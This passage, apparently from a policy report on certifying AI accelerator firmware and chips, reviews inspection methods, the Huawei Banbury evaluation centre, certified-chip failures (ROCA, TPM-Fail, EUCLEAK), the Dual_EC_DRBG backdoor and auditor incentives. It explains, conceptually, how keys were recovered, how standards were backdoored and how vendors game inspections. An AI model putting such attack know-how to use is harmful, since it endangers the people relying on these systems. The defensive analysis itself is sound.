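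A hidden backdoor breaks the assumptions completely, because whoever planted it tried to reduce each reviewer's chance of finding it to zero. It therefore has almost no effect on either list or on the estimate. The estimate is also too low if both reviewers rely on the same AI model, because they will tend to find and miss the same things. If they divide the code between them, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Capture-recapture can therefore indicate that a review missed many ordinary mistakes, but it can't show that no backdoor remains.

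### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

A more direct way to check reviewers is to plant flaws and see whether they find them. In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, did this with Pvote, a voting machine program of about 460 lines of Python that Yee had designed to be easy to review. Yee planted three bugs of increasing difficulty and asked security experts to look for them. They found some but not all. These were good reviewers who knew there was something to find, and the program was tiny, so a laboratory is likely to do worse on an accelerator's firmware.

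*Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar experience at Rice University, where students planted bugs in voting software and audited one another's versions. It reports that the bugs were easy to introduce and difficult to detect in an audit. Puschner and colleagues ran the equivalent test for chips, and their inspectors found 37 of 40 changes.

Planted flaws can also help estimate the number of genuine ones. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 40 genuine ones, they have probably found about 80% of both, which suggests 50 genuine flaws in all. This works only if the two kinds are about equally hard to find. The person who plants the flaws controls their difficulty, so the test can include imitation backdoors, which are usually missing from two ordinary lists of mistakes.

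Showing that a laboratory is reliable takes many planted flaws. A team that misses a quarter of such flaws on average would still find 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a laboratory finds at least 95% of them, the certification body would have to plant 59 and the laboratory would have to find them all. That is too many for a single review of a small component, but a certification body could add up a laboratory's results over several years.

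The certification body should plant the flaws in a separate copy, so that none can reach customers. It also has to give the laboratory this copy before it hands over the vendor's finished program file. Otherwise the inspectors could build their copy, compare it with the vendor's file and use the differences to find the planted flaws.

### How far testing can go

If inspectors miss some flaws, perhaps years of successful operation could show that what remains is harmless. Testing can provide good evidence of moderate reliability, but aviation aims for failure rates that are almost impossible to demonstrate this way. Suppose a product fails at random once every billion hours on average. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is:

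*e*<sup>−*T* / 1,000,000,000</sup>

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, *T* must be large enough for that chance to fall to 5%. This takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

Running many copies at once seldom shortens testing enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli noted that aerospace projects could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

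One possible shortcut, which engineers sometimes use, is to extrapolate from how a program's reliability improves as they remove bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. Butler and Finelli calculated that the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years on average.

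The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the answer that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers would again need an impractical amount of time to show that such failures are rare enough. The same concern applies to the proposal to combine three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, at least if they all run the same software.

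In 1993, the London software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that a program that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of running another year without failure, if nothing else is known about it. They accepted that other evidence, such as a proof or a good development process, could justify more confidence, but doubted that anyone could use it to establish a failure probability as low as one in a billion.

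These limits are less severe for AI accelerators in one respect, because so many accelerators are in use. An operator with 100,000 identical accelerators would accumulate 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But the operator would have to notice every failure, including wrong answers that don't cause a crash. A new firmware version could introduce new faults, so hours on the old version would count for less. And if a fault depends on the date, running 100,000 accelerators on the same day tests that date only once.

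Components that rarely handle inputs can be easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a day and testers can try ten a second, they could reach the same flight target in about 1.3 years. This approach might work for the code that starts an accelerator, if a simulator can run it fast enough. Ashmore (2014), who worked for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore warned that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could measure reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

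All of these calculations describe accidents, so even a perfect record over 3 billion hours would say little about security.

### A reporting form

A standards body could require laboratories to report several measures together. The form below combines the methods in this section and is not part of an existing standard. Each entry has a safeguard because a vendor, or a laboratory that wants to please one, could manipulate it.

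| Entry | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Size: privileged lines, interfaces, and area of critical circuits | Move critical code outside the boundary, or hide decisions in data files | The laboratory counts everything that goes into the delivered product |
| Completeness: whether tests and analysis can cover all conditions | Call awkward conditions unforeseeable | The certification body supplies a minimum list, including attacks |
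| Effort: hours, and lines read per hour, for each part | Spend the hours on easy code or give the work to beginners | The laboratory reports critical parts separately, with each reviewer's experience |
| Coverage: share of the code that people read and tests ran | Write tests that run the code without checking the answers | The laboratory breaks the code on purpose and counts how many changes the tests catch |
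| Proof: properties, version and assumptions | Prove something trivial, or assume the difficult part | The laboratory publishes the exact claim and reruns the proof |
| Attack score: points for the cheapest attack found | Take credit for secrecy, or try only difficult attacks | The laboratory adds a score that treats the design as public, and lists the attacks it tried |
| Planted flaws: number planted and found | Plant obvious flaws, or tell the reviewers where they are | The certification body plants them in secret |
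| Remaining flaws: estimate from two separate lists | Let the reviewers share notes, so that their lists overlap | Each reviewer submits a list before seeing the other |
| Operation: hours without failure | Count idle machines and older versions | The laboratory counts only checked work on the certified version |

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020) requires laboratories to score an attack as a whole. If they could score each step separately and add up the results, they could make almost any attack look difficult by dividing it into enough steps.

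The form would also make the S.A.F.E. programme's short public reports more informative. Readers could usually tell a careful review from a careless one by the hours and the planted flaws, neither of which would reveal anything secret about the product.

The certification body should set a separate minimum for each entry instead of combining them into one score, which would let a vendor make up for a poor result on planted flaws by paying for thousands of extra hours on code that can't reach the model. The minimums should also depend on the component. For a root of trust, the standard could require two independent readers for every line and a high attack score with the design treated as public. No laboratory could meet those terms for a large driver at a reasonable cost, so the vendor would have to isolate the driver from the model's weights or accept a certificate stating that the inspection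 was partial.

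## What expert inspection has found and missed

Nobody can tell how good an inspection was until outsiders have had years to look for what it missed. Britain has published unusually detailed reports on a laboratory that spent more than a decade inspecting one company's telecoms equipment. Researchers have found serious flaws in chips certified at some of the highest levels available.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

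The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about relying on a Chinese company for important networks. The centre's inspectors examined the source code and equipment that Huawei sold to British phone and broadband companies.

The government used several controls to stop Huawei, the centre's owner, from steering the work. Inspectors needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they got it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the list of products to inspect, and GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious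 enough to matter nationally, Huawei could get the details later than the others, as happened in 2019.

From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre to the National Security Adviser every year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board worked by consensus, but if the members disagreed, GCHQ could decide.

The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year. According to HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the 2020 audit found that Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, and that the letter authorising the centre's director to manage its money and staff had expired in December without a replacement. The board concluded that neither problem had affected the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter, outside the audit, that had in practice limited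 the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect.

The audit did not assess the inspectors' skill. The NCSC reviewed that separately and each year called their expertise world class. Because the NCSC also directed the work, a review by another body would have been useful, but the inspectors' findings are good evidence that they were skilled.

The centre, which inspected one vendor's products for one country, had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, despite the pandemic. Twenty-four covered single products, five covered phone companies' whole installations, and one assessed software quality. The NCSC wanted every relevant product inspected at least once every two years, which the centre had managed in 2018 and 2019.

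### What the inspectors found in Huawei's code

The most detailed findings come from 2018, when the centre compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, which connects mobile phones to the network. Huawei had meant the later version to include its security improvements.

The inspectors looked at how the software used OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts network traffic. A well-managed product needs one up-to-date copy, so that engineers can repair a flaw in one place. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the earlier version contained 70 complete copies of four OpenSSL releases, and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The later version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some of which dated back to 2006.

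The inspectors also counted calls to unsafe functions in the program for a circuit board that handled data from untrusted sources. These functions copy or write data without checking that it fits in the space reserved for it, so an attacker who sends too much data to one may be able to take over the device. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions.

| Task | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
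|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | 22% |
| Writing formatted text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | 9% |

Some of the source code was also misleading. Programmers had defined a function with "SAFE" in its name that called the unsafe version. An inspector who read only the lines that used it would have thought Huawei had fixed the problem. The board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice". The count came from the finished program because the misleading names no longer mattered there.

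The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 and considerably more in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) says the NCSC attributed the increase to inspectors becoming more effective and examining some especially badly written components. The NCSC did not think Huawei's products had got worse.

Repairs sometimes caused new problems. In 2019 the inspectors found critical flaws in broadband equipment that ordinary users could reach. Huawei fixed them on time but added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. The inspectors caught this because they examined the repair as well as the original code. Any certification scheme therefore has good reason to require retesting after repairs.

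### Eight years to match the code to the product

The centre was also supposed to show that the source code matched the programs in use, apart from differences it could explain. It first tried in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. In December 2016, Huawei committed to sending all of it. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) says Huawei redelivered the code for all the earlier products in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the inspectors had received before.

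Having the complete code was not enough, because Huawei could not build its own products the same way twice. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools were long out of date. Components with the same version number could differ significantly.

| Year of inspection | Single products evaluated | Progress in matching code to products |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product, not yet in use in Britain |
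| 2018 | 39 | No British company could install that product, and checks on others were unfinished |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight product builds |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight product builds, with a promise to cover every official release for British phone companies from December |

The inspectors worked for about eight years before they could link more than one product to its source code. Even in 2019, Huawei matched products to source code through a special project for Britain, not through its normal development process. A standards body could avoid much of this delay by refusing to start an inspection until the laboratory has successfully rebuilt the product.

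### Why skilled inspectors gave "limited assurance"

In each of its reports from 2018 to 2020, the oversight board concluded that it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment. The first reason was that the code had not been matched to the equipment in use.

The inspectors also had too many versions to examine. In 2019 Britain's four mobile networks used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which differed so much that the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a single global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries.

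Old components were a longer-lasting problem. Many of Huawei's circuit boards used another company's operating system, which was due to leave normal support in 2020, although Huawei planned to support the boards for longer. All the programs on a board shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the rest. Finding this problem took a few meetings, but correcting it meant sending engineers to sites all over the country. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to be updated or replaced.

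Most importantly, the centre's inspections could not make Huawei a better engineering company. In 2018 Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software. The NCSC asked for a detailed plan but was not convinced by what it received. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre had reported that year, but new inspections still showed no overall improvement in quality, so each new product was likely to need as much work as the last.

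The NCSC said in 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state. That is reassuring about the defects the centre found, but it is weak evidence that there was no backdoor. In code with hundreds of ordinary mistakes, an attacker could easily disguise a deliberate one or exploit one that was already there.

The NCSC regarded the findings as a sign that the arrangement was working, which seems fair. Without the centre's work, which made the defects "fairly well understood", Britain could not have given even limited assurance. Phone companies used the reports to protect their networks, mainly by making it hard for outsiders to reach the vulnerable equipment. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain. But the board could only advise, so it repeated its poor verdict for three years while the equipment stayed in use.

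The reports cannot show how Huawei compared with its competitors, because no other large supplier to British networks had a similar centre. Comparable inspections of Ericsson or Nokia might also have found embarrassing faults. Huawei was the only supplier whose faults were publicised every year, which probably discouraged others from volunteering for inspection.

### The centre and Huawei's equipment after 2021

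American sanctions changed British policy more directly than the inspections did. They stopped Huawei from using many American components and technologies, so it had to redesign its products. The NCSC feared it would be unable to give enough assurance about some of the redesigned products, and in July 2020 it advised phone companies to stop buying them. The sanctions also applied to the centre, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and made it harder to buy inspection tools. In November 2020 the centre moved into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly but which was not on the American sanctions list.

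In October 2022 the UK government legally ordered 35 network operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). They could not install any more in the meantime. They also had to remove it from the core of their networks by the end of 2023, and could use it in no more than 35% of their full-fibre broadband networks from the end of October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK*.

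The government had first proposed earlier deadlines for these last two requirements. Donelan (2022), the responsible minister, explained in *2022 Statement of the 5G Network Removal of Huawei Equipment* that the original dates could have cut off millions of customers of a few operators. Replacing AI accelerators might be easier, since they sit in a few buildings, but a buyer that depends on one vendor would have a similar problem.

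The oversight board seems to have stopped publishing reports on the centre at about the same time, after its 2021 report. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites the Telegraph, which attributed the decision to stop publication to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* says that work continued in Banbury, but that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. The company still appears to be in business. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, an entry in a commercial database, lists accounts for 2024 and a routine filing from December 2025.

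The silence is a pity because Huawei equipment is still allowed in British broadband networks. Outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei kept its promise to match every release to its source code or whether its $2 billion programme eventually worked.

### Three certified products that failed

The Huawei centre found many flaws but never certified anything. Chips for passports, payment cards and security keys are certified, often at much higher assurance levels than other products. Three well-known failures involve chips or firmware that hold secret keys, much as the root of trust in an accelerator does. A plus sign after an assurance level means the vendor added requirements to it.

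| | ROCA (2017) | TPM-Fail (2019) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was flawed | Infineon's software for generating RSA keys | A security chip from STMicroelectronics and security firmware from Intel | Infineon's software for signing with elliptic-curve keys |
| Certificates | Common Criteria EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 for the chip, FIPS 140-2 for the firmware | Common Criteria, up to EAL6+ |
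| How long the flaw lasted | At least five years | Up to six years in Intel's processors | 14 years |
| Evaluations passed | Several, because many certified chips used the software | At least one for each certificate | About 80 |
| Who found it | Researchers in Brno and Venice and at the company Enigma Bridge | Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Lübeck and San Diego | Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company |

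### ROCA and the fast primes

An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. Anyone can see their product, which is part of the public key, but working out the primes from it should take far too long to be practical. Finding suitable primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon, a German chip maker, used a shortcut. Its software generated primes of the form

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

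where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* are random. "Mod *M*" means the remainder after dividing by *M*. This guarantees that *p* has no small factors, so the chip can find a prime faster. But it also makes *p* much less random than it should be, and an attacker can use the structure to recover the primes from the public key alone.

The structure is easy to detect. Dividing an affected public key's product by 11 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10, whereas an ordinary key can leave any of ten remainders. With 37, an affected key gives only three of the 36 possible remainders. An ordinary key would fit the affected pattern in both tests about one time in 60, and would almost never fit it in the whole series of tests.

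The researchers estimated that one processor core would take at most about 140 years to break a 2048-bit key, a common size at the time. An attacker could finish much sooner by renting many processors, for $20,000 to $40,000. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the flaw and had to suspend their certificates in November 2017.

The inspectors had probably seen the shortcut, since it was part of the design. Infineon said afterwards that the method had gone through thorough reviews before use, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. If so, checking the code against its specification would not have helped, because the specification itself was flawed. The researchers noticed the pattern without source code, by generating large numbers of keys on many kinds of card and comparing them. A standard should prohibit unpublished methods of generating keys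 unless independent mathematicians have reviewed them.

### TPM-Fail and the stopwatch

A trusted platform module, or TPM, stores a computer's keys and signs its attestations. Some TPMs are separate chips, while others are firmware inside the main processor. In 2019 Daniel Moghimi and colleagues measured how long TPMs from four makers took to sign messages. They found that Intel's firmware and a chip from STMicroelectronics took different amounts of time depending on secret information, but they found no usable leak in the products from Infineon and Nuvoton.

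Each signature of this kind uses a new random number, which the TPM must keep secret. Intel's firmware finished slightly sooner when the number began with zeros. About one number in 16 begins with four zero bits, so 1,300 signatures include roughly 81 such numbers. Knowing four bits of each gives the attacker about 325 bits of information, which is more than the 256 bits in the key. The researchers recovered Intel's key from about 1,300 signatures in less than two minutes. They needed nearly 40,000 signatures to recover the key from the STMicroelectronics chip. In another test, they recovered a server's key over a network by timing 45,000 connections.

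The inspectors had less excuse for missing this leak than for missing ROCA. Researchers had known about timing attacks since 1996, and the protection profile for the certified chip covered them. Finding the leak required only timing measurements and some statistics. The laboratory may have concentrated on attacks that need physical access, or measured too few signatures to detect a small difference in timing. A certification body could solve this cheaply by requiring a standard timing test for every operation that uses a secret key, and publishing the number of measurements.

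### EUCLEAK and about 80 evaluations

Infineon's chips passed that timing test in 2019, but they had a related flaw that the test did not detect. Signing requires calculating the inverse of the secret random number. Infineon's software used a method whose steps depended on the number, so the chip's electromagnetic radiation varied with it. Roche showed that an attacker with a few minutes' access to a YubiKey 5, a popular device for secure login, could record this radiation and later calculate the secret key. The attacker would have to open the device and use equipment worth roughly €10,000.

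Roche concluded that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95<sup>80</sup>, or less than 2%. So either the evaluators had almost no chance of finding it, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation seems likely, because laboratories reuse earlier results when a vendor puts the same software on a new chip. The 80 evaluations may have included only a few careful examinations of this code.

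The laboratories also had the source code and could test chips with keys they knew, whereas Roche had to work out Infineon's method by studying a similar chip from outside. Experts on such attacks usually concentrate on the multiplication step of signing and may have assumed that the inversion step was safe. Certification bodies should occasionally send old code to a new laboratory without showing it the earlier results.

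Certification then complicated the repair. Infineon had written a patch by the time Roche published the attack in September 2024, but as far as Roche knew, the patch had not yet passed an evaluation. YubiKeys sold earlier could not receive new firmware.

### What thousands of certificates show

Three failures cannot show how often certification fails. The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in Brno tries to study certificates in bulk. Several of the researchers who found ROCA also worked at the university.

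Adam Janovsky and colleagues examined the Common Criteria in a study published in 2024. Certification bodies publish their certificates and reports mostly as documents for people to read, so their project's software downloads tens of thousands of these documents and extracts details such as the product, its assurance level and any other certificates mentioned. It then tries to match each product with entries in the US government's public vulnerability database. The project also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but the study tested security requirements against vulnerabilities only for the Common Criteria.

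A companion study from the same year mapped the links between 5,394 Common Criteria certificates. A passport, for example, may rely on a certified chip, and the laboratory evaluating the passport then accepts the chip's certificate instead of examining the chip again. The study found that at least 10% of the certified products, or about 540, relied on just a dozen components. Accepting earlier certificates saves a lot of repeated work, but a flaw in one of those components can affect hundreds of certified products. Before the study, nobody had an easy way to list those products. When another flaw like ROCA appears, such a map could help buyers find out within hours whether they are affected.

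The study of vulnerabilities found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that stricter inspection caused the difference. The products with high assurance levels are often smart-card chips, which do less than operating systems or routers and would probably have fewer flaws even without inspection. Chips are also harder to examine. Researchers can download an operating system and start looking for flaws the same day, but a locked chip takes expensive equipment and months of work, so chips may have fewer reported flaws partly because fewer people look for them.

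Matching certified products to database entries also introduces errors. The database may name a product differently from the certificate, or list a flaw in a feature that the laboratory never had to examine. A better comparison would use similar products of about the same size and popularity that differ only in how deeply they were inspected. Such products are hard to find because vendors choose their own assurance levels.

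### How much the failures count against certification

Critics of certification can fairly say that experts who had the source code and charged high fees missed flaws that small teams of outsiders found. EUCLEAK is particularly hard to excuse because Roche was a skilled attacker with physical access, the kind of attacker the products were certified to resist.

However, the known failures are a biased sample. Researchers like to attack certified products because breaking one attracts attention, which also makes the failures well known. Inspectors' successes are mostly invisible because vendors normally fix what a laboratory finds before the public report comes out. The Huawei centre, where inspectors found hundreds of problems a year, is a rare case where outsiders can see how much inspectors find.

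Comparing certified products with uncertified ones gives only weak evidence of what inspection achieves. Companies that pay for certification may already care more about security, and their customers may protect the products better. Of the two TPMs, the chip with the EAL4+ certificate took about 30 times as many signatures to break as Intel's firmware, which had only a FIPS certificate. That could be due to better inspection, but it could as easily be due to the products' different designs.

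Defenders of certification also point out that a certificate indicates a certain level of resistance to attack, not perfect security. EUCLEAK required someone to take the device, open it and use specialised equipment, and a thief can attack most uncertified devices much more cheaply. This defence works for a security key in somebody's pocket, but less well for an accelerator's root of trust, where a single stolen key could let a state forge attestations about a data centre and €10,000 would be a trivial expense.

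The evidence supports requiring inspection, since the Huawei reports make it hard to believe that vendors find all their serious mistakes themselves. But it does not support treating a high assurance level as proof that a chip is safe, or counting repeated certificates as independent confirmation. Certification bodies could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the number of serious flaws that each evaluation found before release and the number that outsiders found afterwards. They already have most of the pre-release figures, and sec-certs has begun compiling the later ones.

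## Governing the certification body

A certification body could publish how many serious flaws its laboratories missed, but it would probably prefer not to publicize its failures. Vendors, laboratories and governments often want a particular verdict. How well a scheme resists their pressure depends largely on who writes the requirements, who picks, pays and can remove the inspectors, and who sees the inspectors' findings.

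### Who writes the requirements

Other laboratories may notice if somebody corrupts one of them, but every honest laboratory will enforce the flaw in a corrupted standard. A standard was probably corrupted this way in 2006, when NIST published one that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of producing random numbers for encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking other countries' codes, had helped write it.

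The method relies on two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the number. In slightly simplified form, the generator takes a secret number *s* and calculates:

output = *s* × *Q*

next secret number = *s* × *P*

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which *P* = *e* × *Q*. They can multiply a single output by *e*:

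*e* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*e* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

The result is the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces afterwards, including encryption keys. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, but they only need to try about 65,000 possibilities to recover them.

The standard listed values for *P* and *Q* without explaining where they came from. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could know *e*, though they did not accuse anyone. NIST kept the method in the standard. Six years later, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the method the default in one of RSA's products.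 RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *e*. Laboratories could not have protected buyers either way, because a product had to use the listed points to get a FIPS 140-2 certificate, even if its vendor had generated safer ones.

Even a government that trusts its own spies should worry about this kind of flaw. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG with a different *Q*. In 2012 somebody had replaced that *Q* with another, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic.

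A standards body can prevent this particular trick by deriving every constant from a public recipe, such as the hash of a well-known phrase. It should also record who proposed each requirement, and answer serious technical objections in public by a deadline. If it cannot answer one, it should suspend the requirement. These rules work only if the body has enough experts of its own to judge the answers. Outside reviewers told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA.

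### Vendors that shop for lenient laboratories

Ross Anderson and Steven Murdoch, security researchers at Cambridge, argued that vendors have too much influence over laboratories. In 2008, they and Saar Drimer examined two card-payment terminals common in British shops. On one, a criminal could push a paperclip through a hole in the case and record card details and PINs. Both terminals had passed security evaluations, but the researchers could not get the evaluation reports.

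Their explanation was economic. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and wants a certificate quickly and cheaply. The cardholders who may lose money have no say. Strict laboratories therefore lose customers to easier ones, and over time the surviving laboratories become more lenient. Certification bodies are supposed to stop this, but they may hesitate to be tougher than their foreign counterparts, because under the Common Criteria a vendor can take its product to another country instead.

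A vendor can get a seriously flawed product certified by shopping among laboratories, even if each one would probably reject it. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 20% chance of passing the product, independently of the others. A vendor that can try all five without disclosing earlier attempts has a 67% chance of getting a certificate. The certification body could make this much harder by registering every evaluation before it starts and showing abandoned ones to the next laboratory.

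Defenders of the system reply that laboratories need to protect their reputations and keep their accreditation. The cases that Anderson and Murdoch collected do not show how common leniency was, because nobody had independently measured what the laboratories should have found. An experiment on factory pollution did include such independent measurements.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factory chose the auditor and paid for the audit, typically about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

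Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years, while the rest kept the old system.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

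The researchers also sent the colleges to factories under the old system, and the results were damning. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives the figures for particulates (fine dust in smoke).

| Factories under the old system | According to auditors | According to repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
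| Just under the limit | Nearly 75% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false reading of this kind. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation, because Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

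In response, the factories' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the regulator later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015.

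The experiment cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of it. The parts probably depend on one another. If auditors were assigned randomly but nobody repeated their checks, for example, a factory could still bribe whichever auditor arrived.

### Repeat checks on code and chips

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries, while J-PAL thinks similar reforms would probably work elsewhere. Copying the random assignment and the central fund seems reasonable for inspections of AI hardware and software. Each vendor would pay the certification body a fee based on the component's size and complexity, and the body would pick the laboratory at random and pay it for the hours required. The vendor could object to a laboratory that also worked for a competitor, but not because a laboratory was known to be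 strict.

Random assignment is less effective when few laboratories are competent. If only three can inspect an accelerator's root of trust, the vendor will soon know them all, and each will expect to assess that vendor's products again.

Repeat checks are much harder to use for firmware than for pollution. A second pollution reading shows within days whether the first was about right. If a second laboratory finds a serious flaw in firmware, the first laboratory missed it, but an honest team can also miss a flaw. If the second laboratory finds nothing, the code may be sound or both laboratories may have missed something.

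Suppose a laboratory does only cursory reviews of ten products, each of which contains a serious flaw. If the certification body rechecks 20% of reviews at random and a recheck always exposes the flaw, the laboratory has an 89% chance of being caught at least once. If a recheck exposes the flaw only half the time, the chance falls to 65%. A 65% chance is still a useful deterrent, although each recheck costs about as much as a proper inspection.

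Planted flaws are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings, because the certification body knows what the laboratory should find. It could base part of a laboratory's pay on how many planted flaws it finds. It should not pay for every genuine flaw reported, since that would encourage long lists of trivial ones. It can also judge old inspections by the flaws that outsiders find years later, but by then the people responsible may have left.

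### Who sees the findings

Careful inspection can still fail to protect people if the vendor controls what reaches the certification body. Boeing's 737 MAX is a clear example. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the people who designed the aircraft know it best. Around 45 FAA staff supervised about 1,500 of these employees.

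The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights in 2016. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing also got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

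Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS, software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down, as "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would react within seconds. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this test, but none of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings activated MCAS, killing 346 people.

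The failure was partly due to pressure on Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In an internal survey from 2016, 39% of these employees said they had experienced undue pressure. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve new representatives individually and manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

A chip vendor could hide a change in the same way, by describing new firmware as a minor update so that inspectors might not re-examine the part that matters. The laboratory should get a complete list of changes directly from the vendor's code repository and decide for itself which are minor. Anyone inside a vendor who approves work on the certification body's behalf should be required to report bad test results to that body. The laboratory should also send its findings to the vendor and the certification body at the same time, much as the Huawei centre normally did.

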